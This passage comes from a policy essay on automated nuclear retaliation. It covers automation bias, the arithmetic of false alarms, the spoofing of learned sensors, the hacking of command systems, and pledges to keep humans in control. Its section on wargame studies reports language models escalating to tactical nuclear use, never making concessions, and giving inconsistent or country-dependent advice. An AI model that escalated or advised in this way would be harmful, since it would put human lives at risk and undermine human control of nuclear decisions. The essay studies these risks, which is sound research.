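These students still followed the aid when their instruments showed it was wrong, even though they guessed that it was right only about 82 per cent of the time. The true figure was 94 per cent. A second experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. Neither a partner nor an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction made a significant difference. Explicit training about these errors cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. These results suggest that requiring two officers to agree may not be enough to make a launch bunker safe, though students in a laboratory had far less reason to hesitate than officers with nuclear weapons would.

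More recent evidence is more favourable to training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then offered them advice, sometimes from an AI system. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested also influenced the cadets more than whether it was a machine. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so training had not made the cadets better at accepting good advice. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and only a few bonus points at stake.

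### Learned models

A learned model could weigh many kinds of evidence together, as Petrov did, but its estimate of how common attacks are would depend on how many simulated attacks were in its training data. Suppose that half of the training examples are attacks and the model's scores are accurate for those examples. A score of 97 per cent then means that the evidence is about 32 times as likely to appear in an attack as without one. If the real chance of attack that day is 1 in 10,000, the same evidence raises it only to about 0.3 per cent. Engineers don't know the real chance, so they can't correct the score for it.

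Simulations can also omit the cause of the next false alarm. A simulation of satellite images built before 1983 might have included sunlight and clouds but not the particular combination that triggered the Soviet false alarm that year.

Spoofing means deliberately feeding false signals to a sensor or model. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues warned that attackers could alter data so that deep-learning systems misidentified it with high confidence, and that no known method fully prevented this. Models are much better now, but the motives for deception remain. An enemy planning a disarming attack would want the model to miss it. A third party that wanted a war, or a hacker who didn't understand what he had broken into, might cause a false alarm.

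Spoofing also weakens the protection that a second sensor provides. The 99 per cent figure in the example assumes that errors are independent, but an attacker who can fake one signal will try to fake the other at the same time. Two models trained on the same simulations may also misclassify the same fake signal. If the trigger is a loss of contact with the capital, an attacker can set it off without AI by jamming communications or cutting a cable.

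A state might go further and use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge the whole crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on wargames with such models, describes an early study in which five models, now obsolete, played out a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

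Newer models reason much better but are not clearly more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear attack was rare, and only Gemini ever chose it deliberately. No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions.

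In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, however, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Payne also programmed occasional accidents, in which the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model, so its opponent could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack. Accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war twice, both times after it had already chosen an extreme action.

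*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency by asking eight models the same multiple-choice questions five times each. In crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options include threats, and the models chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. That is much rarer than in Payne's games, probably in part because a crisis can't build up over a single question, and there is no winner or loser.

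The models' advice also varied by country. In otherwise identical scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Still, a North Korean officer who consulted such a model would get more aggressive advice than an American officer facing the same facts.

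A state could make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its randomness setting or taking the majority answer from many runs, but the answers could still be wrong. Gemini had the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios and also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

None of these studies tested whether a model can judge if a warning is real, as Petrov had to. *Age of LLM* (2026), which pits models against each other in a strategy game, includes an early-warning signal for nuclear launches, but it never went off in any recorded match. How current models would respond to a false warning is still unknown. The other experiments show that models' choices can change with the deadline, the name of the country or a repeat of the same question, none of which should determine whether a state launches.

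### How far better design could help

People make fatal mistakes without automation too. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Even in Skitka's experiment, students with the unreliable aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it, so the aid was the better choice if every error counts equally.

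In nuclear command, however, a mistaken launch is worse than a missed attack. A state that misses an attack may lose its deterrent, but a mistaken launch may start a war that destroys the state. The *Vincennes* case shows that people can misread correct output from a machine. That is a reason to give officers better information and train them to use it, but it is not evidence that the machine would be safe alone.

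Better sensing is a more promising reply. If the single sensor in the example raised a false alarm once in 100,000 days instead of once in 1,000, about 91 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Horowitz and colleagues think that automation, used properly, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time by processing information faster. A state can have these benefits while leaving the launch decision to a person. The case for automating the launch itself is that it would relieve the pressure to act on a doubtful early warning, as former Soviet officers argued for Perimeter. If automated launch actually replaced launch on warning, it could lower the overall risk of a mistake, even if it sometimes triggered falsely.

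Designers can also require several conditions at once, as in most accounts of Perimeter. Few things other than a nuclear explosion produce the right combination of light, radiation and seismic shock, so a system that required all three would seldom react to anything else. But it would also miss a conventional attack on the leader, and a trigger broad enough to detect one could go off in an ordinary conventional war.

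Extra conditions also make the system more likely to fail when it should work. If each of three sensors has a 70 per cent chance of surviving an attack and reporting it, independently of the others, all three will report only 34 per cent of the time. Requiring any two would raise this to 78 per cent but would also allow more false triggers.

The last reply, that the system can stay off outside crises, is a strong one. Suppose a state has one 30-day crisis in a decade, and its single sensor raises a false alarm on average once every 1,000 days during the crisis and once every 10,000 days in peacetime. A system left on for the whole decade would have about a one in three chance of at least one false trigger. Switching it on only for the crisis would cut that to about 3 per cent.

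But the system would then be on when false signals are most likely. Sunlight reflecting off clouds can cause a false alarm at any time. In a crisis, opponents also jam radios, probe computer networks and fly close to the border, and armies move their headquarters and change their codes. If fighting has begun, bombs may cut the cables that the system monitors. A real attack is also more likely in a crisis, which by itself would make each alarm more believable, but that advantage disappears if false alarms increase in the same proportion. If attacks and false alarms both become ten times as likely as in peacetime, an alarm is still genuine only about 9 per cent of the time.

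## Whether automated retaliation encourages or discourages striking first

Automated retaliation can both discourage and encourage a first strike. It gives an opponent a reason not to attack by making retaliation more likely. But an opponent that knows the system may fire by mistake may conclude that missiles are coming whatever it does, which is a reason to attack soon.

### A model of pre-emption

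Let q be the opponent's belief, as a probability, that the small state will hit it if it waits. L2 is the opponent's loss if the small state hits first, and L1 is its average loss from retaliation if it strikes first itself. Waiting costs q × L2 on average and striking costs L1, so the opponent strikes first if

q × L2 > L1

If L2 is 100 and retaliation would do as much damage as a first strike, L1 is 100 times the chance of retaliation. In the earlier illustration, automation raised that chance from 0.13 to 0.51, so L1 rises from 13 to 51. Without automation, the opponent has reason to strike once it thinks an attack on itself is more than 13 per cent likely. Automation raises that threshold to 51 per cent.

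Automation makes the crisis more stable through its effect on L1 but less stable by raising q. In the table, q rises from 10 to 20 per cent when the state automates.

| Illustrative case | Cost of waiting (q × L2) | Cost of striking (L1) | Does the opponent strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10 | 13 | No |
| Automation that the opponent knows about and believes in | 20 | 51 | No |
| Secret automation, with visible preparations for war | 20 | 13 | Yes |
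| Known automation that the opponent is 90 per cent sure it can disable | 20 | 17 | Yes |

In the last two cases the opponent strikes because q has risen while its own estimate of L1 has hardly changed. If everyone believes in the system, q has to rise above 51 per cent before automation makes a strike worthwhile.

The model assumes that the opponent counts only damage to itself, gains nothing by attacking, and does not mind being blamed for starting a nuclear war. It also assumes that the opponent estimates the chance of retaliation correctly, except where the system is secret. Treating retaliation as equally damaging as a first strike is generous, because a state that has just lost most of its warheads can do less harm. If retaliation did half the damage of a first strike, the two thresholds would fall to about 7 and 26 per cent.

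The least realistic assumption is that the opponent can only strike or wait. A government that fears a mistaken launch can also pull its aircraft back from the border or stop jamming radios, which lowers q directly. If that brought q down to 5 per cent, the government would expect to lose less by backing off than by striking or waiting.

### The case that automation calms a crisis

When an alarm sounds, a leader who expects to die within minutes of an attack must either launch on a warning that is probably false or wait and perhaps never launch at all. If an automated system will retaliate even after his death, he can wait for explosions to confirm the attack.

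The gain could be large. The single sensor in the earlier example had about a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis. A leader who would launch on half of such alarms has about a 1.5 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake. He can ignore all such alarms if he trusts a system that reacts only to nuclear explosions.

Automation also lets a leader trust fewer people with launch authority. A state that relies on predelegation may have to give that authority to many scattered commanders, in case an attack kills some of them. An automated system with a protected trigger and its own transmitters could withhold the launch codes from all of them until the conditions are met. An opponent that understood this would worry less about a nervous commander or a hasty launch, so automation could lower q as well as raise L1.

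This argument depends on the weapons surviving. Podvig cites a Soviet document which suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, and that those launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. At the same survival rate, a state with 20 launchers would have three left. A leader who expects to have three missiles left, facing an enemy with missile defences, still has reason to fire early.

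An earlier trigger might let the missiles launch before they are destroyed, but that would be launch on warning without the leader's decision, and it would remove the delay that was supposed to calm the crisis.

### What Perimeter was for

The main historical support for the argument is the claim that Perimeter's designers wanted to relieve the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning. Thompson made this claim in an interview with Raz (2009) on NPR. He said that Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether a radar signal was an American attack or a flock of geese, and that with Perimeter they could wait and see. He said the system was "built to deter the Soviet Union" from acting on a false warning, and he thought it had made the world safer overall.

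Raz was doubtful because he found it odd that the Soviet Union would not publicize Perimeter as a deterrent, when the United States had heavily publicized its planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, as one. Thompson answered that the two countries thought very differently about deterrence.

Several later studies repeat the claim, but they are not independent of one another. Horowitz and colleagues attribute it to reports from former Soviet officers, citing Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 study for RAND. Barrett writes that the system was meant to make generals confident enough of retaliation to accept it as an alternative to pre-emptive attack or launch on warning. He relies on Thompson, Hoffman and Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command.

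Podvig disputes that Soviet leaders were under such pressure. He writes that in the second half of the 1960s a high-level commission recommended that Soviet forces absorb an attack and then retaliate, and that planners considered launch on warning but rejected it. Because the forces were meant for retaliation and enough of them would survive an attack, leaders did not face a choice between using their weapons and losing them. He describes Perimeter as one of several ways to get an order through after an attack.

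*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the book Podvig edited, is hard to reconcile with this because it names the "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" as the main option in Soviet doctrine. If that is right, leaders did face the pressure that Perimeter is supposed to have relieved. The two accounts may differ partly in terminology. Podvig says that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but only after the first nuclear explosions, and other writers might call that launch on warning.

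The claim that Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait before retaliating describes what its designers intended. It does not show that any leader waited longer because the system existed. The automatic trigger probably never entered service, so any calming effect would have come from command rockets and officers with conditional authority. A state with a small arsenal could try to get the same benefit from similar rockets and officers without automating anything.

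### Preparations that look like an attack

Critics argue that switching on an automated system in a crisis would look like preparation for war. Horowitz and colleagues note that, with nuclear forces in general, a state getting ready to launch under attack may look much like one getting ready to strike first. According to Barrett, Soviet leaders misread preparations in this way in 1983, when they briefly mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for cover for a nuclear attack.

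The switch itself would probably be invisible, but satellites might see the preparations the system needs in order to work. A state that stores its warheads separately, as North Korea may, would have to fetch them and mount them on missiles. It might also move its leader to a shelter and send its launchers out of their tunnels. Each of these steps would also come before a first strike.

This is a weaker objection to automation in particular, because a state relying on predelegation or launch on warning would have to take the same steps. Automation makes the situation worse if a leader takes those steps earlier to have the system ready in time. Announcing the system might help, since an opponent that believed the announcement would have an innocent explanation for the convoys and a larger L1 to consider. But the opponent would have to take the leader's word that the system only retaliates.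 Podvig writes that the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism in the United States.

### A reason to disable the system first

An automated system also gives the opponent something new to attack. If all the sensors report to one computer and one transmitter sends the order, an opponent who breaks into either one may be able to stop the retaliation. According to Thompson, one reason for keeping Perimeter secret was that the Americans would have had a better chance of disabling or tricking it if they had known about it.

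Schneider's later essay *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* links the danger to the network's structure. A centralised network is efficient and easy to control, but it invites deliberate attack because the loss of a single hub may collapse it. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them survives much more damage, but it costs more and is harder to understand, and the essay argues that this complexity makes an accident or a misreading more likely. A poor state that trusts few people would probably build a centralised network.

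Secret access to an opponent's automated retaliation system is also dangerous because it leaves the two sides with different beliefs about whether the system will work. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attacks on nuclear command give states rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. An attacker who reveals the break-in will lose access within days, so he keeps quiet. The owner still believes that retaliation is certain and refuses to give way, while the attacker believes that he can strike safely.

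The intrusion could also set the system off if the trigger treats lost communications as a sign of attack. Barrett adds that a human operator who knows the enemy has cyber weapons may likewise mistake an ordinary network failure for the start of a nuclear strike. An opponent aware of this has reason to leave the system alone unless it is very confident that the intrusion will work.

### War games about nuclear hacking

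The best evidence on how people respond to that temptation comes from a series of war games. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recruited 580 players, including officials, officers, academics and students, who played in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state disputing a border region with an equally strong neighbour.

In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt there and announced that it had taken over. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The researchers randomly gave teams a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command, a weakness in their own, both, or neither. The hack was very likely to work and would stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. The researchers described the weakness in almost the same way.

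No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did.

| Second scenario | Share of teams that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour, no weakness of their own | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour and had a weakness | 11% |
| Could not hack the neighbour | 0% |

In the model's terms, the ability to hack the neighbour lowers L1, because a state that cannot launch cannot retaliate. A weakness in a team's own system should raise q, because the neighbour has more to gain by attacking. The players responded much more to their ability to hack than to their own vulnerability. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that could hack but were not vulnerable used the hack, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the hack wrote one into their plans anyway.

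In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty of these relied on the hack alone, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Only four planned to attack the weapons without the hack.

No team's plan gave fear of being hacked as a reason for using nuclear weapons, and many players said the fear had made them more careful, in some cases because they doubted their own weapons would work. Some vulnerable teams turned to automation instead. One wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces as a warning to the neighbour. Another gave lower commanders authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour. A third would have announced that every nuclear site could retaliate if the country lost the war.

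These choices support the idea that states worried about their command systems find automation attractive. They provide little evidence about whether automation works, because the teams faced no live opponent and nobody played out what happened next. A team could announce a dead hand without finding out whether the neighbour would back down, hack the system or strike at once.

The 115 teams were also spread over four groups, so 21 per cent is probably about six teams and 11 per cent about three, and the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with the hack and teams without it is more convincing. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the hack more powerful than any they thought likely, and 71 per cent of the players were American. The two states in the game were equals, unlike the United States and a state with 60 warheads.

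Technology had less effect in a different set of games. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes crisis simulations in early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. How much AI a rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. A rival's general use of AI may matter much less to decision-makers than the belief that they can switch off the rival's missiles.

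### When a conventional attack is enough

A conventional war can damage nuclear forces unintentionally. Barrett draws on the political scientist Barry Posen, who thought inadvertent escalation was most likely when conventional attacks weaken the victim's ability to strike back. Air forces often begin a campaign by bombing air defences and command posts. In one of Barrett's scenarios, NATO aircraft hit Russian command posts to dislodge troops in Ukraine, and Russian leaders conclude that NATO is trying to stop them from using nuclear weapons. NATO's planners had not foreseen that they would interpret the attack this way.

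The danger is greater when nuclear and conventional forces share communications. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* quotes James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, who argues that both sides in a war between great powers would have strong reasons to attack shared command systems to weaken the other's conventional forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents fast conventional wars as less of a concern, since nuclear planners already expect things to go badly and quickly. But it acknowledges that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional conflict.

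People can mistake a strike that endangers a state's command system for an attack on its nuclear weapons, but they can also find out that they were wrong. A preset trigger builds in that mistake, so no one can correct it during the attack. North Korea's law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, so it would cover many strikes not aimed at the country's nuclear weapons.

A small state might want this result. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state facing an enemy with much stronger conventional forces could use uncertainty about its trigger to limit what the enemy dares to attack.

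An automatic trigger lowers the risk of nuclear war only if it deters enough strikes to offset the greater chance that any remaining strike escalates. In a hypothetical example, a state faces a 4 per cent yearly chance of a conventional strike on its command system, and each strike has a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war from this cause is therefore 0.4 per cent. If an automatic trigger cuts the chance of a strike to 1 per cent but raises the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war to 60 per cent, the yearly risk rises to 0.6 per cent. The trigger would have to deter five out of six strikes to keep the risk at 0.4 per cent.

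The leader might accept those odds, because a successful strike could kill him even if no nuclear war followed. His people and the countries within range of his missiles have less reason to accept them.

### Nobody left to bargain with

Once an automated system's launch conditions are met, it may launch even if both governments want to stop. An opponent that has hit the wrong target can normally telephone, apologise, offer a ceasefire or hold back its next wave of aircraft. These steps will not stop a countdown unless someone who can cancel it receives the message and believes it.

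Automated retaliation is meant to deter a first attack, but it also makes the war harder to limit after one, because it wastes the small state's surviving weapons. A leader with five surviving warheads can threaten to use them if the enemy goes on to bomb his cities, which gives the enemy a reason to stop. A machine that immediately fires all five removes that reason, and the enemy will probably retaliate.

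A person may also decide that the attack came from somebody else. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off nuclear weapons near Washington and, two minutes later, near Moscow. The Moscow explosion triggers Perimeter's sensors and cuts its lines to headquarters. The officer in the bunker, unaware of the Washington explosion, has an hour in which he can launch at the United States. Barrett thinks an attack by a third country could be even more misleading, because it might combine explosions with attacks on communications. An officer might at least wonder who was responsible, whereas a fully automated system with preset targets would fire at them no matter who had attacked.

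Even a state that has done nothing therefore has a reason to fear the machine, which raises q.

A recall code or a long countdown would help, but either would weaken the threat, and a longer countdown would also give the attacker more time to destroy the missiles. The objection is much stronger after a limited or conventional attack than after a massive nuclear one, when there may be little left to bargain over.

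### Secrecy and imitation

A secret system cannot deter an attack, as Dr Strangelove complains in Kubrick's film. If an opponent thinks the chance of retaliation is 13 per cent when it is 51 per cent, the opponent may attack because it underestimates its expected losses by a factor of about four.

Secrecy matters less if the system is meant to reassure the owner's leaders. Thompson said this was the purpose of Perimeter, which the Soviet Union hid even from its own arms negotiators. But an opponent that doesn't know the system has made those leaders more restrained will still expect the small state to launch early, and may plan accordingly.

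If the owner announces the system, the opponent may respond by arming. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on the British public, automated nuclear threats, compared with vague ones, made people see Russia as more dangerous, support military spending more, and support nuclear disarmament less. These results are evidence of a hostile reaction, but not that Britain would automate its own weapons.

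Imitation is more likely between similar states. The United States would gain little by copying North Korea, and South Korea has no nuclear weapons to automate. Both would be more likely to invest in faster conventional strikes and missile defences. Either investment could make North Korea more inclined to fire early. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that fear of a very fast conventional war could also lead countries to adopt launch on warning and predelegation.

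India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours, and if one automated its retaliation, the other could plausibly do the same. If each system had a 3 per cent chance of a false trigger in a crisis, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false trigger would be about 6 per cent. A mistaken launch by one country could also trigger the other's system, which would detect real explosions and retaliate as designed.

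### One bomb on a command bunker

How much these dangers matter depends on how a state arranges retaliation. For example, a small state might be on the third day of a conventional war against a stronger, nuclear-armed opponent. It has 20 nuclear missiles on trucks, with warheads mounted. At 2 a.m. the opponent destroys a command bunker with a conventional bomb to stop orders to the artillery. It does not know that the bunker also carried the leader's line to his missile units. The leader is unhurt in another shelter, but engineers need two hours to reconnect him.

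Under predelegation, a deputy may launch if an attack kills the leader or cuts him off. The deputy knows about the explosion and knows that the leader's line is dead. He can also call other headquarters, send a driver to the leader's shelter and listen to foreign radio. Nobody reports a nuclear explosion, and the crews of all 20 launchers answer their radios. The deputy has no deadline, so he can keep waiting, and the leader comes back on the line at 4.00.

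The commander's worst fear is that the bomb was the start of a hunt for the launchers. If the enemy destroyed a tenth of them every hour, he would lose about four by waiting two hours, so he might decide not to wait. The danger of a launch also grows with the number of people who have the authority to fire. If five commanders each had a 2 per cent chance of firing in those two hours, the chance of at least one firing would be nearly 10 per cent.

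Partial automation delays the decision and gives it to one person. Suppose a machine releases the launch codes to a duty officer in a second bunker after it detects a strong shock near a command post followed by 30 minutes of silence from the leader. Nobody can fire before then, which is an advantage over predelegation. But the officer's only information may be a display showing that the conditions for retaliation have been met. He may work out what happened if he can ring the launcher crews, but otherwise he is likely to trust the machine.

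A fully automated system uses the same readings to start a 60-minute countdown. The missiles launch at 3.00, an hour before the engineers finish. The leader is alive and knows the attack was limited, but he cannot relay this to the system. A three-hour countdown would have prevented the launch, though if the attacker had really been hunting the launchers, the state would have lost about five of them before firing.

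All of this changes if the machine also requires evidence of a nuclear explosion.

| Arrangement | Trigger that a conventional strike can meet | Trigger that requires a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Predelegation | The deputy may fire, or wait for the leader | The deputy has no authority, but could fire if he holds the codes |
| Partial automation | The officer gets the codes at 2.30 and may refuse to fire | The officer gets no codes |
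| Full automation | The missiles launch at 3.00 | No launch |

With the stricter trigger, either machine is safer than a frightened deputy with the launch codes, but neither would retaliate if the bomb had killed the leader.

The opponent also has choices that night. Under predelegation, it can broadcast that it has not attacked any nuclear weapons, and the deputy may hear. Under full automation with the looser trigger, it might learn from intercepted signals at 2.20 that the countdown is running. It would then almost certainly expect missiles at 3.00, so q would be close to 1. Its expected loss would be nearly 100 if it waited and 51 if it struck the launchers, so in the model its better choice is to begin a disarming attack that it never intended.

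The adversary would do better to stop jamming the leader's radios so that he can order a halt to the launch. But it would first have to know that he is alive and that he can and wants to cancel it, and it would have 40 minutes to find out. If it never learns about the countdown, it will continue the conventional war until the missiles launch.

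## Whether pledges of human control can reach the states most tempted

Not building automated retaliation systems is the surest way to avoid a countdown that neither government can stop. The United States, Britain, France and China have each promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not, and neither have North Korea, Pakistan, India and Israel, whose reasons to automate differ widely.

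### The promises and the votes

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use, which covers the warning a leader receives and the transmission of the order, as well as the decision itself. On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither text is a treaty or provides for inspections.

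A year later Mexico, Austria and four other states took the subject to the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23, is not legally binding. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that command systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

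The General Assembly resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Joined the 2022 paper or 2024 statement | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Both | Against |
| Britain | 2022 | Against |
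| France | 2022 | Against |
| Russia | Neither | Against |
| China | 2024 | Abstained |
| India | Neither | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Neither | Abstained |
| Israel | Neither | Against |
| North Korea | Neither | Against |

Governments' stated objections to the resolution had little to do with wanting machines to launch missiles. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school, reports that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and how much they disclose.

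Three of the states that voted against the resolution had already pledged human control, so North Korea's vote against it is not evidence that it plans to automate nuclear retaliation. But North Korea and Israel also opposed two other resolutions that day, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons. India and Pakistan neither opposed those two resolutions nor abstained on them, so they may be easier to bring into an agreement.

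### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York in April and May 2026. Early drafts of their final document mentioned human control, and one called for its "full and effective maintenance at all times" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*). The 21 May draft replaced this with a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that the Non-Aligned Movement, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that had backed some version of the human-control wording, while Russia called it unnecessary. They conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. This is plausible, since Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers in the treaty worked together to remove other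 specific commitments. But Sethi and Samudra describe only Russia objecting to the human-control wording.

The conference then failed to agree on any final document, largely because of a dispute over a sentence about Iran. Even an agreed document would not have applied to the states outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In the latest appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

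### What signing would cost

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents the Biden-Xi statement as a case of rivals with a shared interest in avoiding accidental war. Other states may not make similar statements if, as Horowitz argues more broadly, states take greater risks with AI when they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The states with the most reason to automate retaliation would then have the least reason to give up that option.

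In the earlier illustration, automation raised a vulnerable state's chance of retaliating from 13 to 51 per cent, so a ban would lower that chance by 38 percentage points. A state whose chance was already 95 per cent without automation would give up five points at most, so it would lose little by promising restraint. If North Korea accepted a ban, it would also lose the vagueness of its 2022 law, which may deter an attack whether or not an automated system exists.

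A government that fears its own automated retaliation system, as India's or Pakistan's might, could welcome a pledge of human control that also binds its neighbour. A government that never intended to automate could sign in return for something it wants, but one that did intend to could also sign and then build the system in secret.

### What "human control" would forbid

States broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which actions this covers. States also differ on what a nuclear command system is. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, deciding and directing forces.

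The three texts give different answers when applied to particular arrangements. The table shows one literal reading.

| Arrangement | 2024 statement | 2022 paper | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer with predelegated authority judges whether to fire | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Officers must fire if they lose contact with the leader | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
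| A machine checks the conditions and gives an officer authority to fire | Allowed if he can refuse | Doubtful if he sees only the machine's output | Doubtful |
| A machine launches under a rule the leader set in advance | Disputable | Forbidden | Forbidden by the general demand for human control |

Predelegation satisfies every pledge of human control because a person makes the decision to launch. None of the pledges covers how many people have that authority, how frightened they are or what they know. A state that replaced an automated launch system with 30 missile commanders authorised to fire would comply fully, but might be more dangerous than before.

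Partial automation, in which an officer acts last, is harder to judge. Under the 2024 statement, it is enough that he makes the decision. The 2022 paper also requires human involvement in informing the decision, so someone should be able to check the machine's reading against other evidence. Leaving an officer alone in a bunker with a display and a key may not meet that standard, even though he can refuse to turn the key.

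A leader who sets a rule in advance can argue that he is the human in control, since he chose the conditions and the targets while calm and well informed. On this view the machine only carries out his decision, as a missile's guidance system does. The argument is partly persuasive, but he made his choice without knowing the facts of the attack, and he may be unable to change it when he learns them. During the 2026 conference Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to an automated system, which would rule this arrangement out, but the Biden-Xi wording doesn't clearly do so.

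The resolution's clause about systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" covers only systems that integrate AI, and RSIS takes AI in this context to exclude systems that follow preprogrammed rules. The clause would therefore not cover a trigger like the one Soviet engineers designed for Perimeter, though the resolution's broader demand for human control would.

North Korea might be able to accept all three texts without changing its law, because people are involved at every step if officers carry out the "automatic" strike. A stricter rule could require a person to decide whether to retaliate after the attack has begun, and require that this person be free to refuse and have time to consider information from sources other than the trigger. That rule would forbid a North Korean order to fire after six hours of silence. It would also forbid a British letter of last resort that orders retaliation,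 so Britain would have to give up that option or argue for an exception.

### Checking compliance

A state that pledges human control would have to prove that it has no automated retaliation system or that the system is switched off. That is harder than proving the system is on, which a state must do if it wants the system to deter. Satellites can count silos, but the software for a simple trigger would fit on any storage device, and an inspector would have to rule it out in every bunker.

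It is even harder to check whether a system has been activated. Suppose a state turns its system on only during one 30-day crisis in a decade. An inspector who visited on one random day each year would have about an 8 per cent chance of being there while it was on. In practice the chance would be lower, because few governments would admit foreign inspectors to their command posts in a crisis. The visits would also reveal where those posts are, which is the information most useful to an enemy planning a decapitation strike.

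Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on "firebreaks", which are automated blocks that would stop an AI-enabled action from leading to nuclear escalation. These measures could help governments that want to comply, but a government that wants to cheat could leave an AI system out of its reports or remove a firebreak after the audit.

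Physical arrangements are better evidence of human control than software. Storing warheads apart from missiles rules out an automatic launch, and outsiders may be able to see crews moving and mounting them. But a frightened state will be reluctant to leave its warheads exposed in storage.

### Reducing the need for automation

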